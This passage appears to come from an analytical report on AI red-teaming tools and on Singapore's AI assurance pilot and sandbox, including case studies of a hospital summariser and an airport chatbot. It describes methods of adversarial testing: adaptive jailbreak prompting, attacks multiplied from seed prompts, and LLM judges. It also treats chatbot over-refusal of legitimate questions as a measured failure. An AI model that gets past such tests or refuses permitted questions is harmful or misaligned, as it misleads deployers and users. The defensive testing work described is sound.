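OpenAI has since released another tool, Codex Security, whose open part is much less useful alone. The tool searches program code for security faults, tries to confirm them and suggests repairs, but it doesn't test a model's behaviour. In July 2026 OpenAI published the tool's command-line client, the program that a user installs, under an open licence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*, reports that the scanner behind it remained in a limited beta for approved customers.

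Developers can read the Codex Security client's code without approval, but they need approval to scan anything with OpenAI's scanner. The free edition of Promptfoo doesn't require approval, and part of it works without connecting to OpenAI. Both are "open source" in the sense that their published code carries an open licence, so a buyer can't tell from the label whether a tool depends on its owner to run.

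Restricting Codex Security is easier to justify than restricting most model tests, because a system that finds and confirms software faults can help an intruder as much as a defender, as ARTEX did. OpenAI is similarly cautious with its strongest tool for attacking models, an automated red-teaming model called GPT-Red. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that the company keeps GPT-Red internal to keep its skills from real adversaries. Safety is a weak reason, however, for hosting a plugin that checks whether a telecoms chatbot states its fees correctly, and commercial interest explains that choice better.

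### What has changed since the purchase

The public record shows no retreat from the March promises so far. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), a comparison of 16 tools, found that the MIT licence was still in place on 9 November and that the developers had changed the code that day. The latest release was 0.125.1, from 25 October, up from 0.120.12 in January (Promptfoo, 2026). The October documentation uses a Claude model in its example of how to replace the default grader, so Promptfoo still supports at least one of OpenAI's major rivals.

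The free allowance was 10,000 requests a month in both August and November. The January documentation mentioned a limit but gave no number, so it is unclear whether OpenAI changed it. That documentation also shows that Promptfoo already required its own service for the bias, medical and financial tests before the purchase.

Eight months is a short time, and most of these signs concern the code, where a broken promise would be easiest to see. They can't show whether OpenAI's researchers have looked at customers' transcripts, or whether the hosted attacks have become weaker against OpenAI's models relative to other companies' models.

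More visibly, OpenAI now sells red teaming under its own name. By June 2026, OpenAI's *Red teaming* described OpenAI Red Teaming, a managed service for large companies, and recommended Promptfoo to people who want an open-source tool. It didn't say whether the managed service runs on Promptfoo's technology. Customers of the service may submit only material that they own or have express permission to test, and they need OpenAI's written permission to use it to analyse or report faults in open-source or other third-party code. Requiring OpenAI's permission can prevent unauthorised attacks, but it also lets OpenAI block some research that the code's owner might welcome. Users of Promptfoo's MIT-licensed code don't need OpenAI's permission to study anybody's software.

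The managed service gives OpenAI another reason to keep its best new tests out of the free edition. Promptfoo was also tempted to do this when it was independent, as every open-core company is. But its free users were then its main source of future customers, while OpenAI has many other ways to find customers.

### Other buyers, other interests

Larger companies have been buying scanner makers for some time. The Cisco team that tested DeepSeek R1 had joined the company through such a purchase, and three more deals followed within about a year.

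| Scanner company | Buyer | Buyer's main business | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPLX | Zscaler | Cloud security | Zscaler announced the completed purchase on 3 November 2025 |
| Enkrypt AI | Anaconda | Software for Python programmers | Announced on 4 August 2026, according to Agent Security Index |
| Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | Security software | Agreement signed, but not closed as of 9 November 2026 |

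Zscaler (2025) and CrowdStrike (2026) announced their own deals. RTTNews' *CrowdStrike To Buy Dreadnode, Fiddler AI To Boost AI Trust* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike expects to complete its purchase in the fourth quarter of its fiscal year 2027.

None of these three buyers mainly sells general-purpose chatbots, so they have less reason than OpenAI to favour one developer's model. Zscaler and CrowdStrike also sell protection, so they have the same interest Cisco had. CrowdStrike plans to turn Dreadnode's findings into policy recommendations in Falcon Guardian, its product for protecting agents in use. That can save a deployer time, but the company reporting the fault then profits from one particular way of fixing it.

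CrowdStrike says it will use Dreadnode's testing data to strengthen its own SafeMind models. The announcement doesn't specify whether that data includes customers' transcripts, so customers should ask before their first scan. OpenAI has said less about its plans for Promptfoo's data and hasn't announced any such use, but CrowdStrike's plan shows that the buyer of a testing company can treat test results as training material.

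Other model developers also own scanners. Nvidia owns garak, and Microsoft owns PyRIT. The conflict of interest matters less with garak because its prompts and rules are public, and Fujitsu's researchers could measure its errors without Nvidia's help. A deployer choosing between Claude and an OpenAI model can therefore use Promptfoo to look for faults in each, then compare the two by sending both the same public prompts and having a third developer's model judge all the replies.

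## Singapore's assurance pilot: what deployers needed besides a tool

A deployer that has chosen a scanner still has to decide what to test, find realistic inputs and judge the replies. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot recorded how much work this takes. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched the pilot in February 2025 with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. By May they had matched 17 organisations that deployed generative AI with 16 firms that specialise in testing it.

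According to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), about half of the 33 organisations were in Singapore and the rest came from eight other places, including France, Taiwan and the US. The deployers included banks, a hospital, an airport and a fact-checking service. Nine of the applications were in full use, seven were in beta or open to a limited group, and one was still in testing. Twelve served the deployer's own staff. Fifteen used a language model to summarise text, 13 looked up documents before answering, and three ran agents.

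The pilot required an outside firm to test the whole application rather than the bare model, so it can't show whether a deployer could have managed alone with a free scanner. IMDA and the foundation also chose not to see the test results, so nobody knows how many of the 17 applications had serious faults. The published evidence describes the work of testing. The finding that deployers need experts should be read with some caution, because IMDA wanted the pilot to help create a market for outside testers, but the case studies support it with hours, costs and specific problems.

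### What the deployers wanted to test

Each deployer began by choosing the risks that mattered most to it. The most common concern was inaccurate, incomplete or inconsistent answers, which was a priority for 15 applications. Unsafe content and breaches of industry or company rules were each a priority for nine. Security and improper disclosure of data, which scanners typically test for, were each a priority for only three.

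This partly reflects who took part, since staff have less reason than strangers to attack an internal search tool. But many of the risks were also too specific to measure with a general library of attacks such as jailbreak probes. The bank Standard Chartered has an application that drafts e-mails to wealthy clients. Its tester, PwC, measured how often the drafts contained invented or contradictory claims and how much they varied when the input stayed the same. MIND Interview sells a tool that screens job candidates, and its tester compared outcomes by sex and race.

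Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Ten ran simulations of unusual but innocent use, nine used data made for the particular application, and seven tried adversarial attacks. Five apparently used standard benchmarks, although that bar in the chart is mislabeled. Benchmarks worked for general risks such as toxic language or insecure code, but not for checking answers drawn from a company's own documents, because no public test contains the right answers.

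### A hospital's summaries of medical reports

An application at Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital, reads colonoscopy and tissue reports, extracts the main facts and recommends follow-up. It uses a version of Anthropic's Claude and is supposed to follow guidelines from a US group of medical societies. A mistake in the number or size of growths could lead to the wrong follow-up. Because the text comes from clinical reports, the main danger is an ordinary error, which a jailbreak scan would not test for.

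The hospital had already tried a free tool, which AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes as a well-known open-source metric for the quality of summaries. The hospital doubted that the score was reliable enough to replace human checks. The foundation explains in its main report that such scores may give every claim equal weight, even though a wrong polyp count can make the whole summary useless. A summary with one error among eight equally weighted facts scores 87.5%, whichever fact is wrong.

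SoftServe, the consulting company that tested the application, replaced the single score with separate checks. The hospital's staff and medical specialists wrote down the correct facts and recommendation for each of about 100 anonymised reports. SoftServe's scripts separately compared the application's facts and its recommendation with these answers. Another script applied the guidelines as fixed rules to check whether the application's recommendation followed from its own facts. With these checks, SoftServe did not need a language model to judge whether a summary was good.

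The separate checks showed that the application sometimes got a fact wrong but still made the right recommendation, because several criteria can lead to the same follow-up. Testing only the final recommendation would have missed these mistakes, which could change the recommendation for another patient.

The test had its own weaknesses. The scripts didn't cover some unusual cases, and SoftServe and the hospital did not get round to checking whether the specialists' answers were consistent with each other. SoftServe concluded that extracting one fact at a time was much more accurate than extracting all eight at once. But the case study describes the facts extracted one at a time as the reference answers. If that description is right, the comparison is circular, because one-at-a-time extraction was scored against its own output.

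The hospital had hoped to expand the application without a person verifying every summary. After the test, the partners concluded that a specialist had to stay involved. They suggested that the application quote the source text for each fact, so that a reviewer can check it quickly, and send low-confidence cases to a person. They also thought that a proper estimate of accuracy would need about 1,000 reports. If there were no errors in either test, increasing the sample from 100 reports to 1,000 would lower the upper limit on the true error rate from about 3% to about 0.3%. Someone with medical training would have to label the additional 900 reports.

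### An airport chatbot

The test of AskMax, a chatbot that answers travellers' questions for Changi Airport Group, was closer to an ordinary safety scan. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes how two commercial testers examined different risks.

PRISM Eval, a company in Paris, used its own adaptive tool to send about 27,000 adversarial prompts in six categories, including hate speech and illegal activities. A language model scored the replies from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information, and PRISM Eval counted a score of 3 or more as a successful attack. It also reported the average number of steps needed to get a harmful reply. Cisco did not report a comparable figure when it tested DeepSeek R1.

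The airport still could not tell whether its average was good enough, because there is no accepted threshold for public chatbots. PRISM Eval compared AskMax with bare models from its own leaderboard, but AskMax also has filters and a document store. An average can also hide the easiest attacks. If half of the attacks work on the first step and half on the 39th, the average is 20 steps, the same as if every attack took 20.

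Guardrails AI, from San Francisco, tested for false answers, toxic speech and over-refusal, where the chatbot refuses a legitimate question it could have answered. A jailbreak scan can't detect over-refusal, and a chatbot that refuses everything would get the best possible score, an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%. Guardrails AI generated about 100 realistic conversations for each topic in the airport's knowledge base and ran them on a copy of the system.

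Each risk had its own automated judge. The one for false answers split every reply into separate claims and checked whether the airport's documents supported each one. Guardrails AI needed three or four rounds of adjustment before the judges applied the criteria it had agreed with the airport, and people then read a sample of replies from every topic. Partway through, the testers shifted their effort to recurring problems, whereas a fixed scan would have continued with the original list.

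### What free software doesn't pay for

Two other case studies, both by AI Verify Foundation (2025), include figures for the cost of testing. *HealthHub AI Conversational Assistant* covers a chatbot that gives health information from a government website to the public. *Assure.ai Customer Service Chatbot* covers a product that the systems company Fourtitude built for utilities and public bodies in Malaysia. AIDX, a Singapore testing firm, tested both chatbots.

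| Application | Test material | Reported work | Reported computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital summaries | About 100 reports | About 30 hours | "Minimal" |
| Airport chatbot, PRISM Eval's test only | About 27,000 prompts | About 100 hours, plus a week for the chatbot's developer | None given |
| HealthHub | About 500 benchmark cases and 750 adversarial inputs | About four weeks | $220.80 |
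| Assure.ai | 68 starting prompts and 680 attacks made from them | About three weeks | None given |

Computing was cheap in these tests. The tasks AIDX listed for HealthHub add up to 17 working days. One person doing them all in eight-hour days at $50 an hour would cost $6,800, about 31 times the cloud bill. That bill covers AIDX's own cloud machine but apparently not what the chatbot's model provider charged for the replies. Even so, labour would be the largest cost, and removing a licence fee would not reduce it.

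Much of the work went into connecting the test to the application. AIDX spent three days on each chatbot discussing the test and getting the connection to work. The airport's developer needed about a week to build a link to PRISM Eval's tool, then had to adapt when PRISM Eval upgraded its platform mid-pilot. A scanner that can use a chatbot's ordinary web page, as 0DIN's can, could avoid some of this work. But the hospital's test required access to the steps inside the application, which such a scanner would not provide.

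#### Realistic test data

AIDX found that fixed test sets were inadequate for HealthHub and that artificial attacks often didn't resemble what real users write. For Assure.ai, it also needed to know what would cause offence in Malaysia. Fourtitude, the deployer, supplied that local knowledge in 68 prompts on race, religion, culture and general safety. AIDX then used its own method and software to apply ten types of attack to each prompt, producing 680 attacks.

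Specialist vocabulary causes similar problems. IMDA's *Redefining AI safety* (2026) gives the example of a model that read "collateral" in the medical term "collateral ligament" as a financial instrument, which made the rest of its analysis wrong. The article also recommends testing whether a system is culturally acceptable in a familiar language before testing it in others. If a tester changes the language and the cultural context together, either could be the cause of a bad reply.

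Large numbers of generated prompts are not a complete substitute, and testers can underestimate how many they need. In a guest article in the pilot's main report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI states that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch a failure that happens 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 is only

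1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%.

The number of prompts n needed for 99.99% confidence comes from

0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.0001, so n ≥ ln(0.0001) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 92,000.

The article's broader point, that blind testing for rare failures takes too many prompts, is therefore even stronger than stated. Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred cases. If a failure happens once in 10,000 replies, a test of 300 cases has about a 3% chance of producing it.

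#### Human review

People judged outputs for 13 of the 17 applications and language models for 14, or the reverse, because the main report's table and text disagree. The foundation recommends using language models as judges because people can't read everything, but only after human experts have calibrated them. Four pairs struggled to get enough of the experts' time.

For Assure.ai, experts reviewed only the high-risk replies that had scored badly, so they could catch false alarms but not missed attacks. A reader of garak's hit log has the same limitation. An evaluator without knowledge of Malaysian norms is likely to pass some offensive replies, and the experts would not see them.

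Someone also has to decide what an acceptable score is. The Assure.ai partners found an ASR hard to interpret without something to compare it with, so AIDX ran the same prompts on the underlying model to see how much the product's safeguards helped. In the HealthHub test, replies received between 1 and 5 points, and AIDX warned that an overall score of 4.9 could hide critical risks. As a simplified example, 488 replies with 5 points and 12 with 1 point would average 4.9. AIDX gives 1 point only when a reply fully complies with a harmful request, so for a health chatbot those 12 replies would matter far more than the average.

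### How the pilot used Moonshot and the commercial testers

The AI Verify Foundation has its own free toolkit, Project Moonshot, which tests models and applications. TechNode Global describes the open beta as suitable even for users without technical knowledge and lists IBM, the telecoms company Singtel and the investment company Temasek among the toolkit's development partners.

The organisers wanted lessons from the pilot's tests to guide Moonshot's development, but the main report doesn't record any pair using it. For most applications (ten), the testers used their own proprietary platforms. For the rest, they combined custom scripts with their existing libraries. The pilot therefore provides no comparison between free and commercial tools. It also isn't evidence that Moonshot performed badly, because commercial testers prefer tools they already know and sell.

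The hospital case comes closest to such a comparison. Its free metric was inadequate, and the improvement came from medical specialists and purpose-built Python scripts, not from a better commercial scanner. For the airport, PRISM Eval's proprietary tool provided an adaptive attacker that could send tens of thousands of prompts and would be hard for a deployer to build. But the tool was designed mainly for bare models, and the partners concluded that it needed more techniques suited to complete chatbots.

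IMDA has since tied Moonshot to a guide for deployers, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, which sets out tests for five risks and gives guidance on how much testing to do and what scores are good enough. The draft that came out of the pilot had four risks: false answers, undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. Moonshot can run some of the tests. Together, the guide and software address the lack of expertise more directly than a scanner alone, although a general guide can't give a hospital the correct answers to test against.

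### Permission to attack a system

A deployer usually controls only part of its application. Assure.ai runs on Anthropic's Claude and gets its filters and document search from Amazon. A test sends hostile prompts through all these services. AIDX had Fourtitude's authorisation to access the chatbot, but the case study mentions no permission from Amazon or Anthropic. If a provider's systems flagged a test as misuse and suspended the account, the chatbot could stop working for its ordinary users.

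*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that the rules AI companies use to deter misuse also discourage honest safety testing. It asks major developers to commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect public-interest researchers from legal action, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both because a promise not to sue doesn't help them test a model they can no longer access.

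The main difficulty is that a criminal and a researcher can send the same prompt. If a developer protected anyone who claimed to be testing, criminals could easily make that claim too. Requiring researchers to register first would let the developer choose its own critics and turn away the least welcome ones. An independent body could decide instead, but it would have to answer quickly, because a researcher who waits six months for approval may end up testing a model that the developer has already replaced.

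The proposal would also leave many deployers unsure whether it covers them. A bank that tests its own chatbot mainly to avoid losses may not count as doing research in the public interest, and neither may the commercial firm it hires. A promise from the model's developer also doesn't bind a cloud company that hosts the model or supplies a filter. A deployer is safest getting written permission from every company whose service the test will use. The permission should specify the tester, the account, the dates, the kinds of attack and the maximum number of requests. Using a separate account for testing would reduce the risk to the live product. A deployer that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can't be suspended by a model provider, but still has to follow the model's licence.

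Testers also need practical access to the system. The airport's test required a temporary increase in the number of requests the system would accept. Five pairs in the pilot had problems with the speed or capacity of the connection, and five ran into confidentiality, privacy or security limits, which in some cases restricted access to system prompts or to the application itself. Testers also struggled to install their platforms inside a deployer's network in the time available. Free software that runs entirely on the deployer's machines has an advantage because the data don't have to go to an outside firm.

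### The sandbox that followed

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. The foundation allows up to three months for each test. The sandbox offers deployers guidance and introduces them to testing firms, but it doesn't provide a software environment. The firms work in their own environment or the deployer's.

Moonshot is optional in the sandbox. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), participants who don't use the free tools where they would apply are asked why. Their answers could eventually show why testers prefer their own platforms. The organisers charge nothing, but the testing firms may charge, especially if they have already done a free test in the programme. In 2025, IMDA was working on partial funding for deployers.

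Participants keep the results confidential between deployer and tester, but publish the test design, the difficulties and the effort involved. This information helps other deployers plan their own tests, but is much less useful to a patient who wants to know whether a health chatbot is safe.

Applicants must also add something new to the organisers' knowledge. This makes sense for research but makes the programme less useful as a public service, because a firm with an ordinary chatbot may need a test as much as one with a novel agent. The organisers have not applied the rule very strictly. The 2026 cases include a retailer's chatbot that answers questions using a list of approved answers.

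By May 2026, the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total appears to include the pilot, because AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 30 cases, 17 from 2025 and 13 from 2026. Three of the 13 deployers from 2026, including Changi General Hospital and Fourtitude, had also taken part in the pilot. Their return suggests they found the first test worthwhile, but it also means the programme had reached only about ten new deployers in a year.

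The newer cases confirm that tests depend heavily on the application. A Thai bank's technology company had its internal chatbot tested in Thai, English, a mixture of the two and Thai written in Roman letters. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* describes a test of LawNet AI, which answers legal questions for the Singapore Academy of Law. Small changes in a question's wording could change the correct answer, so the test data needed enough context to leave only one correct answer. Resaro also found that it had to check whether answers were complete and supported by the cited sources, as well as correct.

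#### Accrediting the testers

Deployers who hire a tester also have to judge whether it is competent. OWASP's vendor criteria help them ask the right questions. Singapore plans to do some of the checking for them by accrediting testing firms, under a scheme that its digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced on 18 May 2026. The scheme is expected to open in the third quarter of 2026, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. Assessors will check a firm's technical methods against guidelines such as the Starter Kit, and review its track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months.

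The scheme covers companies that offer testing as a service, so a free scanner can't qualify by itself. Applicants must also commit to doing business in Singapore and show that they are financially sustainable, which could exclude a foreign non-profit or a small research group with excellent methods. The published criteria don't include the error rates of a firm's automated evaluators, although Fujitsu's work on garak showed how much those can matter.

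Accreditation applies to the tester and doesn't certify any AI system as safe. The foundation warns that a test covers an agreed set of risks at one moment and doesn't cover later changes to the system. The deployer is still responsible for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Voluntary tests and legal duties

Singapore's programmes let deployers decide whether to test. The Starter Kit is voluntary, the sandbox gives no regulatory approval, and neither requires a company outside the programme to test its chatbot or keep scan results.

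Illinois SB 315 requires large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to undergo independent audits from 2028. The requirement doesn't apply to a hospital or retailer that only uses such a model. An audit of the developer also wouldn't test whether the hospital's own application extracts the right number of polyps.

An international standard could eventually give ordinary deployers a common way to test. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* announces a proposal, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI systems. It is meant to make results easier to reproduce and compare. Participants in the pilot had asked for this because they wanted two testers who examine the same system to reach the same result. The proposal is not yet a standard, and even a finished one normally becomes binding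 only when a law or contract requires it. A customer that wants evidence sooner can write its own requirements into the contract, including which risks the deployer must test, who checks the evaluator, and which changes to the application require a new test.
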